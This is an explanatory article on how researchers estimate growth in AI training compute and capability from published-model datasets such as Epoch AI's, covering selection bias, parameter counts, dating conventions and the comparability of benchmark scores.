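# Estimating AI capability trends from published results: missing compute figures and small samples

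## What literature-derived AI datasets record

A literature-derived dataset of AI models is a table compiled from papers, announcements and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish alongside a model). Each row describes one model, with columns for details such as its release date, its size and the amount of computation used to train it. The compilers copy the figures that developers published and calculate some of the missing ones, but they do not train or test the models themselves. Estimates that the computation used to train leading AI systems grows by a factor of four or five each year usually come from a line fitted to such a table.

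The largest public table belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. One of its rows describes Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. The row serves as the running example in Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's columns, because few recent models have better documentation. Shortened, and with the training data filled in from Meta's paper, it looks like this:

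| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2-70B |
| Organization | Meta AI |
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 |
| Parameters | 70 billion |
| Training data | 2 trillion tokens, 1 epoch |
| Training compute | about 8e23 FLOP |
| Training hardware | 1,000 NVIDIA A100 chips |
| Training time | 1,728 hours |
| Confidence | "Confident" |

A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights and biases, which set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, which is 70 billion for Llama 2-70B.

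Language models are trained on tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text before the model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a rule that splits every number into its digits, so that "2023" becomes four tokens. A different vocabulary would give a somewhat different count for the same text. The "1 epoch" in the row means that Llama 2-70B went through its 2 trillion training tokens once.

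FLOP stands for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The notation 8e23 means 8 × 10²³, an 8 followed by 23 zeros. FLOP counts work done, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate and describes the speed of a chip. The A100 chips that Meta used can each perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second. Touvron and colleagues report 1,720,320 hours of chip time for the 70B model, which would have kept a single A100 busy for about 196 years. (The row's 1,000 chips and 1,728 hours multiply out to nearly the same total. Since 1,728 hours is exactly 72 days, somebody probably worked back from the total and rounded.)

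Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. It normally covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments and abandoned attempts. *Records* defines the column as pretraining, the long first phase on general text, plus fine-tuning, the shorter phase that adapts a model to a use such as conversation. But Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the companion guide to the calculations, puts fine-tuning in a separate column. The entry for Llama 2-70B is based on pretraining. Meta did not state a figure in FLOP, so Epoch AI's notes give two estimates, 7.7e23 from the chip time and 8.4e23 from the parameters and tokens.

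Those two estimates lie within 9% of each other, but the label "Confident" allows for a much wider range. Epoch AI defines it as a 90% interval extending a factor of 3 in either direction, which for this row is about 2.7e23 to 2.4e24 FLOP. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), which is typically compute.

Epoch AI fills in incomplete dates by convention, entering the 15th when a source gives only the month and 1 July when it gives only the year.

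The row does not record how well Llama 2-70B performs. Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of answers that the model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, Touvron and colleagues report 68.9 for Llama 2-70B and quote 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both scores are "5-shot", meaning the model sees five worked examples before each question. Epoch AI keeps scores like these in a separate dataset of more than 40 benchmarks, so anyone relating performance to compute has to match the two datasets model by model.

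### Logarithmic scales and rates of growth

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that it took about 5e17 FLOP to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose victory in a 2012 competition set off the present wave of deep learning. Llama 2-70B took roughly 1.6 million times as much. On a one-metre-tall chart with a linear scale and Llama 2-70B at the top, AlexNet and everything before it would sit less than a thousandth of a millimetre above the bottom.

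Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. One such step is an order of magnitude, or OOM. AlexNet then sits at 17.7 and Llama 2-70B at 23.9, a distance of 6.2 OOM. The scale has a second advantage: a quantity that grows by the same factor every year traces a straight line. If C is training compute and t is time in years, the line is

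log₁₀ C = a + b·t

where a sets the height of the line and b is its slope in OOM a year. The yearly growth factor is 10ᵇ. The doubling time, meaning the time in which the quantity doubles, is log₁₀ 2 divided by b, which comes to 0.301/b years or about 3.6/b months.

The two models are 6.2 OOM and a little less than eleven years apart, so the slope between them is just under 0.6 OOM a year. Since 10^0.6 is 3.98, that means growth of about 4 times a year, or a doubling every 6 months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also reports 0.6 OOM a year, from a line fitted to 72 models from 2010 to 2022.

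| Slope (OOM a year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 24 months | about 6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 18 months | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 9 months | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 6 months | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 months | about 3,200 times |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

The top row is roughly Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

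Rounding a published slope can cause large errors in growth estimates. Sevilla and colleagues list a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude per year and a doubling time of 5.7 months, although a slope of exactly 0.6 would give 6.0 months. Both figures are correct because the slope is rounded. Any slope between 0.55 and 0.65 rounds to 0.6, so annual growth could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 times. Over five years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about three.

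A "Confident" label allows a compute estimate to be off by a factor of 3, or about half an order of magnitude (OOM). At 0.6 OOM a year, compute grows by that much in nine or ten months. A trend covering a decade and six OOM is still clear despite errors of that size, provided they are not all in the same direction. OpenAI's team aimed only for accuracy within a factor of 2 or 3, which was enough to show very fast growth across a 300,000-fold range. Over two years, however, the trend rises by only 1.2 OOM, so a factor-of-3 error in one entry is 40% as large as the whole change.

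### The main datasets

Amodei and Hernandez set the pattern in May 2018. Of the inputs to AI progress, they chose to measure compute because operations can be counted, whereas improvements in algorithms and data are hard to quantify. Their chart of 15 systems showed compute doubling every 3.4 months, and OpenAI later extended the chart back to 1959.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues gathered 1,058 papers by benchmark for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to find out how much improvements in performance depend on more computing power. The papers covered fields such as image classification and machine translation, and many gave no details of compute.

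In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues again studied growth in training compute over time, using 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They hoped to show how much of recent progress came from scale and to improve forecasts of advanced AI. Their dataset became Epoch AI's present database, which is now meant to track the main factors behind progress in machine learning generally. The database has 3,731 rows, but only 1,429 of them (38%) include training compute, so most are less complete than the row for Llama 2-70B.

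### What the data are for

Researchers use these tables to estimate how fast training compute grows, how fast capability grows, and how much of the capability growth comes from more compute.

Estimating a trend in compute requires only two columns, date and FLOP. Capability is harder to record because it has no natural unit. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and different developers report different benchmarks.

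The share of progress that compute accounts for is harder still to estimate, as Meta's models illustrate. The smallest Llama 1 and the smallest Llama 2 both have 7 billion parameters, but the first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the second on 2 trillion, which doubles the compute. The MMLU score rose from 35.1 to 45.3. The extra compute may explain part of the gain, but Meta had also cleaned its data more thoroughly, changed the mix of sources and doubled the length of text that the model can take in at once. Two rows of a dataset are not enough to separate these causes. Researchers try to separate them by using many rows to compare models with similar dates but different compute, or similar compute but different dates.

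Errors in trend estimates carry over into the forecasts that use them. Sevilla and colleagues recount that in 2022 Lohn and Musser projected the future cost of training from the 3.4-month doubling time for training compute and concluded that the pace was unsustainable. Sevilla and colleagues' own data gave a doubling time of about six months. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the faster rate and about 1,000-fold at the slower one.

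Regulators rely on the same data because some laws now set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 2-70B used about a twelfth of that. The threshold was still in the text of 27 July 2026, shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, citing an estimate by Epoch AI.

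The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose. The Stack, a technology news site, cited Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be. The second number is large because many developers do not publish their compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre that Sevilla co-wrote, argues for regulating by compute because developers can estimate it before they build a model, outsiders can check the figure, and no other measure available before release works better. The study also concedes that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computation while answering. It recommends using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most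 advanced models of the day, not to mark a fixed level of ability.

If that is the aim, the threshold has to rise as fast as compute does. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.1 times a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and roughly 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020. To keep pace for three years, a threshold would have to rise about 70-fold at the lower rate and 125-fold at the higher one. The EU has not changed its threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

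Researchers produced every growth rate quoted here by choosing models, extracting the figures that developers had published, calculating missing figures, fitting a trend and stating its uncertainty. Early choices limit every later step. For instance, Amodei and Hernandez included only well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute, so a large model whose developer published too little could not affect their 3.4-month doubling time.

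## Which models enter the dataset

People compiling a dataset can take every paper that reports a result on a chosen benchmark, or they can list the models they consider important. The two methods produce different samples, so a growth rate found in one may not hold in the other.

### Searching by benchmark

Thompson and colleagues searched arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without full peer review, for the names of tasks and benchmarks. They then read the papers and recorded each model's score, size, hardware and running time by hand. They got 166 models from 127 papers for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, but only 40 models from 227 papers for CoNLL 2003, a test of picking out names in news text.

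With this method, nobody has to judge whether a model matters. But a model can enter the dataset only if its developers wrote a paper, posted it where the compilers search, and tested the model on the chosen benchmark. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which uses software to gather results on network-shaped data, found that only about 80% of the papers from three leading conferences in 2022–2024 were on arXiv. Commercial models without a paper are missing from the dataset.

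Until Papers with Code disappeared in mid-2025, dataset compilers could check their searches against it. The website, launched in 2018, linked papers to code and collected their results in leaderboards. Thompson and colleagues used it as a cross-check, and Sevilla and colleagues took models from it. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the site's benchmark tables and leaderboards are not fully recoverable, and that Hugging Face, the company that took over the project, has not replaced the site's tool for extracting tables from papers. Coursera describes two surviving archives, neither of which includes anything published since July 2025.

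The loss mainly affects new models, because people compiling datasets had already copied many of the older results. In June 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced a replacement that uses AI agents to read papers. So far he has processed only high-impact papers that he already knew contained the best results, so his collection is closer to a list of important models than to the results of a full search.

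### Epoch AI's rules

Sevilla and colleagues built the list behind Epoch AI's database from literature reviews, histories of AI, earlier datasets, highly cited conference papers and personal suggestions. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the current guide to selection, requires a model to have reliable documentation, a component that learns, and evidence that it was trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one further criterion. Epoch AI lists such a criterion for 1,128 of the 3,731 models.

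The criteria have changed. The first column below lists those in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and the second lists those Kumar and Manning quoted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Criterion | Early 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | none | over $1 million | over $1 million or at least 1% of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater |
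| Use | "significant use" | over 1 million monthly users | over 1 million monthly users |
| Performance | advance on a recognized benchmark | state of the art, typically on a recognized benchmark | state of the art, typically on a recognized benchmark |
| History | historical relevance | indisputable historical significance | significance equivalent to the other criteria |
| Staff discretion | none | none | at least as notable as the other criteria require |

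A benchmark counts as recognized if it has 100 citations, or ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI can also accept other convincing evidence that a model was the best of its time. Epoch AI's example of a rejected model comes from a study of how performance scales in board games. The study used little compute, had few citations and did not try to set a record.

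Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, does not mention the higher citation bar or the relative cost clause, so anyone comparing an older analysis with a newer one has to find the rules that applied to each.

A changed rule can bend a trend that spans the change. Suppose that Epoch AI applied a stricter rule only to new entries, and that these were on average twice as large as they would have been under the old rule. The data would then contain a step of 0.3 OOM. With models spread evenly over ten years and the change in the middle, an ordinary least-squares line would turn the step into extra slope:

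1.5 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.045 OOM a year

True growth of 4.0 times a year would look like 4.4. With only four years of data, it would look like 5.2.

Applying the new rule to every row removes the step, but citations take years to build up. A cheap, influential model from 2016 has had a decade to reach 5,000 citations, while a similar one from 2025 has had about a year. Recent models therefore more often have to qualify through cost or heavy use, which favours large models and again makes the trend line too steep. Sevilla and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 and chose models from 2020 onward by subjective judgement.

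While the cost threshold is fixed at $1 million, models that qualify on cost alone can fall further below the most expensive models each year as the most expensive runs grow, which holds down the average. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the relative cost clause sets the threshold at 1% of that model's cost, so the threshold rises as the highest cost rises.

The words "to date" matter for Llama 2-70B, which Epoch AI lists as notable partly because of its training cost, estimated at about $1.10 million. If Epoch AI compared it with a later model costing more than $110 million, Llama 2-70B would no longer qualify on cost, though its 16,911 citations would still make it notable.

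### How many models the database contains

Epoch AI counted 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and its documentation now lists 3,731. DataHub, a site that redistributes the data, has about 21,600 rows in files last updated in March 2026. These include roughly 7,400 notable models and 1,600 frontier models.

The larger figures almost certainly come from counting lines instead of models. Many cells contain abstracts or notes, and a line break inside a cell can make one model look like several rows. The file size supports this explanation. DataHub's full file is 5.72 MB, so 21,600 rows would average about 265 characters each. That is too short for a typical abstract, and 85% of the models in Epoch AI's table have one. With 3,500 models, the average would be a more plausible 1,600 characters.

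### What counts as the frontier

Analysts interested in the most advanced systems usually fit a trend only to the largest models. Epoch AI's documentation now defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 5 by training compute when it was released, and labels 138 models this way. Other Epoch AI pages use the top 10. The *Changelog* records a clarification of the criterion in May 2025 but does not include the old wording.

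A top-10 rule produces a lower line than a top-5 rule because it adds smaller models. The two lines have the same slope only if the gap between the largest models and the next few stays constant over time. Either rule needs a compute figure for every candidate. If a very large model has no figure, a smaller model takes its place.

Record-setters are a narrower group of models that each used more compute than every model before them. Sevilla and colleagues found 26 between 1952 and 2022 after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program. They warn against relying on trends in record-setters because a few expensive projects can dominate those trends. Excluding the two versions increased the number of record-setters after 2016 from seven to nine, since later models no longer had to exceed their compute.

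For their main analysis, Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score, which measures how far a model lies from the average of its contemporaries:

Z = (log C − average log C) / standard deviation of log C

Sevilla and colleagues used a Z-score to compare each model's training compute with that of models published within 1.5 or 2 years of it (the paper gives both figures). They removed models with a Z-score below −2, which often came from newer fields such as poker. They called models from 2016 onward with a Z-score above 0.76 "large-scale" and fitted a separate trend to them.

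Sevilla and colleagues first picked the outliers by looking at the chart, then chose thresholds that would select the same models. The threshold is therefore not independent evidence that two groups exist. In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of models would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and their rule selected a similar share, 20 of 83 (24%).

Sevilla and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. At 0.54, the large-scale group grew to 32 models and its doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the result does not depend much on the exact cut-off, at least within that range. The 32 models make up 39% of the total, compared with the 29% expected from a bell curve, which hints at a surplus of large models. With only 83 models in total, this evidence is weak, and the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction.

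Kumar and Manning instead include every model within a chosen distance of the largest. Within one order of magnitude, they counted 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A top-5 rule keeps the number of places fixed, so it would hide those changes.

### Biases that move the line and biases that tilt it

Selection can make a trend line too high without changing its slope. Suppose the models in a dataset are always three times as large as the average model of their year. The line is then 0.48 orders of magnitude too high, but the doubling time is correct. If that factor instead rises from 3 to 30 over ten years, it adds 0.1 orders of magnitude a year to the slope, and growth of 4 times a year looks like 5 times a year.

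| The dataset favours | Effect on height | Effect on slope |
|---|---|---|
| Published models over commercial ones | too low if the missing models are large | too shallow if more large models go missing over time |
| English over other languages | probably small | probably small |
| Recent models over old ones | early years too high if only famous models survive | too shallow if recent years include many small models |
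| Large models over small ones | too high | depends on whether large models grow faster or slower |

The table describes bias relative to all models. Someone studying only the frontier wants to favour large models, so for them the last row is not an error.

Sevilla and colleagues list unpublished corporate models among the possible reasons compute appeared to grow more slowly for large models than for others. They expect little language bias because most machine-learning research is in English, and they think the same is almost certainly true of research on notable models.

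Adding the same proportion of little-cited models in every period would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent little-cited papers are easier to find than older ones, so a larger dataset is likely to gain more small models at the recent end. Sevilla and colleagues predicted that this would slightly lengthen the doubling time they had found for the years before deep learning.

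Epoch AI's table is now about 30 times as large as the original list but has only 215 models from before 2010, many of them from textbooks and reviews. The prediction therefore matters more to users of the full database than to those who use only the notable models.

Favouring large models had the opposite effect in Sevilla and colleagues' recent data, where compute doubled more slowly among large-scale models than among the others. Adding more small models would have lowered the trend line and shortened the average doubling time.

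Epoch AI tries to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Until they are added, the newest entries may include too many large models. If so, a trend fitted to the data will be too steep.

### The parameter gap

Selection may also partly explain a gap in model sizes. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied the parameter counts of 238 notable models. For the period since 2020, their dataset had many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but none in between. Derek Jones, whom they credit with spotting the gap, had suggested that the two groups of models used different computing infrastructure.

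To test whether the gap arose by chance, Villalobos and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets from a single exponential trend with random scatter. They measured the widest gap in each dataset between two groups of at least ten models, and estimated the probability of a gap as large as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. This estimate must involve some extrapolation, because 10,000 simulations are too few to measure such a small probability directly. The probability was 0.02 for the 71 language models alone.

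The second figure is more informative, since the gap is mainly among language models, but it is also much less dramatic. Villalobos and colleagues tested a pattern that people had already noticed, so a low probability is less surprising than it would be for a prediction made in advance.

They considered several explanations:

- **Infrastructure.** Jones thought that specially built computers became cheaper than ordinary cloud hardware at about 50 billion parameters. Most models on both sides of the gap, however, ran on types of chip that cloud companies rent out.
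- **Training across machines.** One machine with 8 or 16 chips can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Going further requires engineers to split the model across machines, and once they have done that work, a much larger model may be better value than a slightly larger one. The technical threshold is real, but developers did not name it as a major reason for their choices.
- **Running the model.** A single chip could hold a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Splitting a finished model across chips is easier than splitting a training run, though, so this limit seems less important.
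- **Unequal access to compute.** Rich companies could afford huge models and other groups could not. This does not explain why the dataset contains models from rich companies below the gap but none inside it.
- **Competition with GPT-3.** OpenAI's GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Developers who wanted to beat it may have gone straight to very large models, while those below the gap worked on other problems.

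Villalobos and colleagues found the last explanation best supported, but they were not sure it accounted for the whole gap. Word2vec, a word-representation system, had caused an earlier jump of similar size that left no gap.

Some models of the missing size did exist. Anthropic had one with 52 billion parameters, but it did not meet the inclusion criteria. The compilers also left out the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and the 39-billion-parameter version of Naver's HyperCLOVA, because they took only the largest model from each paper. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that this rule explained the gap, since they still found it odd that no paper's largest model was in that range.

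The selection rules may nevertheless have strengthened the effect of competition. A language model with 40 billion parameters that failed to beat GPT-3 would not have qualified as notable by setting a record. Competition gave developers less reason to build such a model, and the rules gave compilers less reason to include one if it was built.

A single line fitted to the 129 models from 2018 to 2022 gives parameter growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. Splitting the data at the gap gives 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for the smaller models and no identifiable trend for the larger ones. Villalobos and colleagues lean towards the split but warn that it may overfit such a small sample.

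### Forecasting the number of large models

A dataset that misses half of all models can still give the right slope for a trend if it misses the same kinds of model every year, but its count of models will be too low. Kumar and Manning faced this problem when forecasting how many models would exceed regulatory thresholds.

The forecast uses 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and leaves out 2024 because entries for that year were more likely to be incomplete. It first projects the total compute available for AI, with median growth of 4.1 times a year, and assigns 30–40% of it to training models for release. It then divides that training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past. In a typical case, models within one order of magnitude of the largest receive about 90% of the training compute, and those in the next order of magnitude down receive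 9%.

Across 1,000 simulations, the median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median was 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

Kumar and Manning treat the medians as leaning towards a lower bound, because notable models are only a subset of all models. This reasoning only accounts for which models are included, so the real number could still be lower than their forecast if total compute grows more slowly than they assumed.

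The dataset probably omits few models near the frontier. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP probably met at least one notability criterion. A model trained with 10²² FLOP was much less likely to meet one.

That argument weakens over the forecast period. The median projection includes three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028. A model just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then use less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, and many such models might not be notable. They would probably also fail the 1% cost test under Epoch AI's present rules. The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore likely to miss a larger share of models in 2028 than it would have in 2023.

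The 90% interval does not account for this selection error. Kumar and Manning advise using the full interval because its upper end offers some protection against an undercount. They also ran versions that give more compute to smaller models. When they tested their method on 2020–2023, every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. However, those counts came from the same database and years they had used to build the forecast, so the test could not detect models that Epoch AI had left out.

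## Reading parameter counts and benchmark scores from papers

After choosing the models, people compiling a dataset fill in each row from whatever the developers published. A developer may give two parameter counts, several dates and a dozen scores for what looks like one model. The compilers need rules for which values to record, and those rules can change the estimated trend.

### Parameter counts

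Epoch AI has parameter counts for 2,377 of the 3,731 models it tracks (64%) and training compute for 38%. Developers usually state the parameter count. If they describe only the architecture, someone compiling the data can add up the parameters in each layer. A fully connected layer, in which each of N inputs feeds each of M outputs, has about N × M parameters, one for each connection.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. The version it uses represents each token as 1,024 numbers, and the calculation assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

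| Part of the Transformer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 18 attention layers, which combine information from different tokens | 22 million |
| 12 fully connected blocks | 101 million |
| Output layer (1,024 × 30,000) | 31 million |
| Two embedding tables, which list the numbers for each token (30,000 × 1,024 each) | 61 million |
| Total | 215 million |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports 213 million parameters, so the sum looks right, but the match is partly luck. The calculation gives each of the 16 parallel parts of an attention layer 64 numbers as input, when each part receives all 1,024. Correcting this adds about 53 million parameters. The calculation also counts the output layer and the two embedding tables separately, but the Transformer uses one table for all three. Correcting that removes about 61 million. The total is then 207 million, which is still close to the reported figure. A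 compiler who checked only the total would have missed both mistakes.

Some researchers leave embedding tables out of parameter counts because looking up a row takes almost no calculation. Epoch AI counts them as parameters but assigns them zero FLOP. In the corrected sum, the table makes up 15% of the Transformer's parameters, compared with less than 1% for Llama 2-70B. Leaving it out would lower the Transformer's count by about 0.07 OOM, so this choice rarely matters much.

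Mixture-of-experts models cause a bigger problem. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B gives both parameter counts, 235 billion in total and 22 billion active for any one token. Epoch AI's parameter column is for all learnable parameters, so the entry should be 235 billion, but its compute formula uses only the active experts. Confusing the two counts for this model causes an error of more than a factor of ten.

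An error in a parameter count can also cause errors in other figures estimated from it. For example, when papers on image recognition gave a model's size but not its operations per pass, Thompson and colleagues estimated the operations from the size.

### Dates

Epoch AI's date column may give the day of publication, announcement or release, which can be months apart. Thompson and colleagues took the month from each paper's arXiv number. They dated the paper on GPipe, a Google system for training large networks, to November 2018 because its number is 1811.06965v5. But "v5" marks the fifth version, and authors sometimes add results when they revise, so this method could assign the original date to a score that was added later.

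When a date is missing the day, Epoch AI enters the 15th, which is off by about two weeks at most. Entering 1 July when only the year is available can be off by six months, about as long as training compute takes to double. These errors go in both directions, so they mostly add scatter.

A gradual change in how models are dated would affect the slope. Suppose the dates for the oldest models in a dataset come from papers published six months after training, while those for the newest come from announcements made as soon as training ended. Ten years of progress would then span nine and a half years on the chart, and a slope of 0.6 OOM a year would look like 0.63.

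### Scores under one benchmark name

Benchmark scores need more care than parameters or dates, because two scores with the same label may not measure the same thing.

Papers sometimes report different metrics for the same benchmark. For SQuAD 1.1, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, researchers report either exact match, the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one, or F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. XLNet, the best model that Thompson and colleagues found, scored 89.9 on exact match and 95.1 on F1, while humans scored 82.3 and 91.2. Comparing XLNet's exact match with the human F1 would make the model look worse than humans, although it beat them on both metrics. Thompson and colleagues list exact match as the criterion for SQuAD but fit their trend to F1. This matters because they worked with error rates, and XLNet's error is about twice as large on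 exact match (10.1%) as on F1 (4.9%).

Test settings can differ even when the metric is the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Each program uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, run from 0 to 1. When the prompt and temperature were changed, the average score of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is not statistically significant. With only 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 points.

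Weaker models can lose many points for the way they format an answer. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scoring program gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. An improvement from 15% to 30% on this test could therefore come partly from learning to follow instructions.

Settings affect scores much more when a model has to act instead of just answering. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that a model must fix by editing code. The model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

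gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both scores for GPT-5.1, 76.3% as reported by OpenAI and 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold. These figures are second-hand, but the gap is about the size one would expect from the GPT-5 result. It is also about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The post attributes the gap to the scaffold alone, which goes too far because it also reports that Epoch AI removed unstable tests and adjusted its prompts.

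Several other choices can change a score:

- A tester may allow more than one attempt per question. A model with a 60% chance of success on every attempt scores 60% with one attempt, but about 99% if any of five independent attempts can count.
- Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they compute before answering. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's servers through a service called OpenRouter, the setting did not reach the model, and all three effort levels performed the same.
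- A tester may not run every question. Technical problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.
- The connection to the model can matter. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own programming interface and the standard one.

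People who compile benchmark scores rarely have enough information to correct for all the differences in how models were tested, so they use simple rules. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine scores from Epoch AI's own runs and outside sources, covering 38 benchmarks, into one scale. When a model has several scores from different settings, they keep the highest. They leave out agents built for a single benchmark, because these rarely have scores on other tests and could make a model look more capable than it is.

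Keeping the highest score prevents one bad test setup from lowering a model's result, but it favours models that many people have tested, which tend to be the famous ones. If four runs measure the same true ability with random errors of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average.

Better scaffolds can also make a trend steeper. If each year's models run with better software than the last, a line through the best scores reflects progress in both the models and the software around them. That may be fine for estimating what AI systems can do, but it is a problem for relating scores to training compute, because a better scaffold can raise a score without changing the training compute figure.

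### Developers' scores and independent runs

Developers choose their own benchmark settings and have a reason to pick ones that raise their scores. Epoch AI checked for this by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
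| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But the test could easily miss a small bias, because with standard errors this large, a single comparison can only detect score inflation of about 4 to 6 points or more.

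Pooling the models gives a slightly more sensitive test. Mistral did not publish a score, so its row uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven models have published scores higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is about 1 point, so the gap could be due to chance.

The difference is larger for an older Anthropic model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. The comparison of eight models leaves this version out because it uses Claude Opus 4.1 as Anthropic's model. If the 3 points are a standard error, as in Epoch AI's charts, the difference would be clearly significant by the same test. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings but cannot tell which ones, because testers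 often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

The agreement on GPQA Diamond does not mean that scores on SWE-bench Verified will also agree, because developers have many more settings to choose in a coding test with a scaffold than in a multiple-choice test.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Running a test independently does not help if the model saw the questions during training. Epoch AI warns about this especially for MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, because many developers have given their models extra mathematics training. To keep its test logs out of training data, Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle that blocks web crawlers. Agents with internet access can also find answers during a test, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

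Leakage of benchmark questions into training data is likely to make a trend too steep. It cannot affect models trained before the benchmark came out, but it may affect any later model, and it becomes more likely as the benchmark grows popular and copies of its questions spread across the web.

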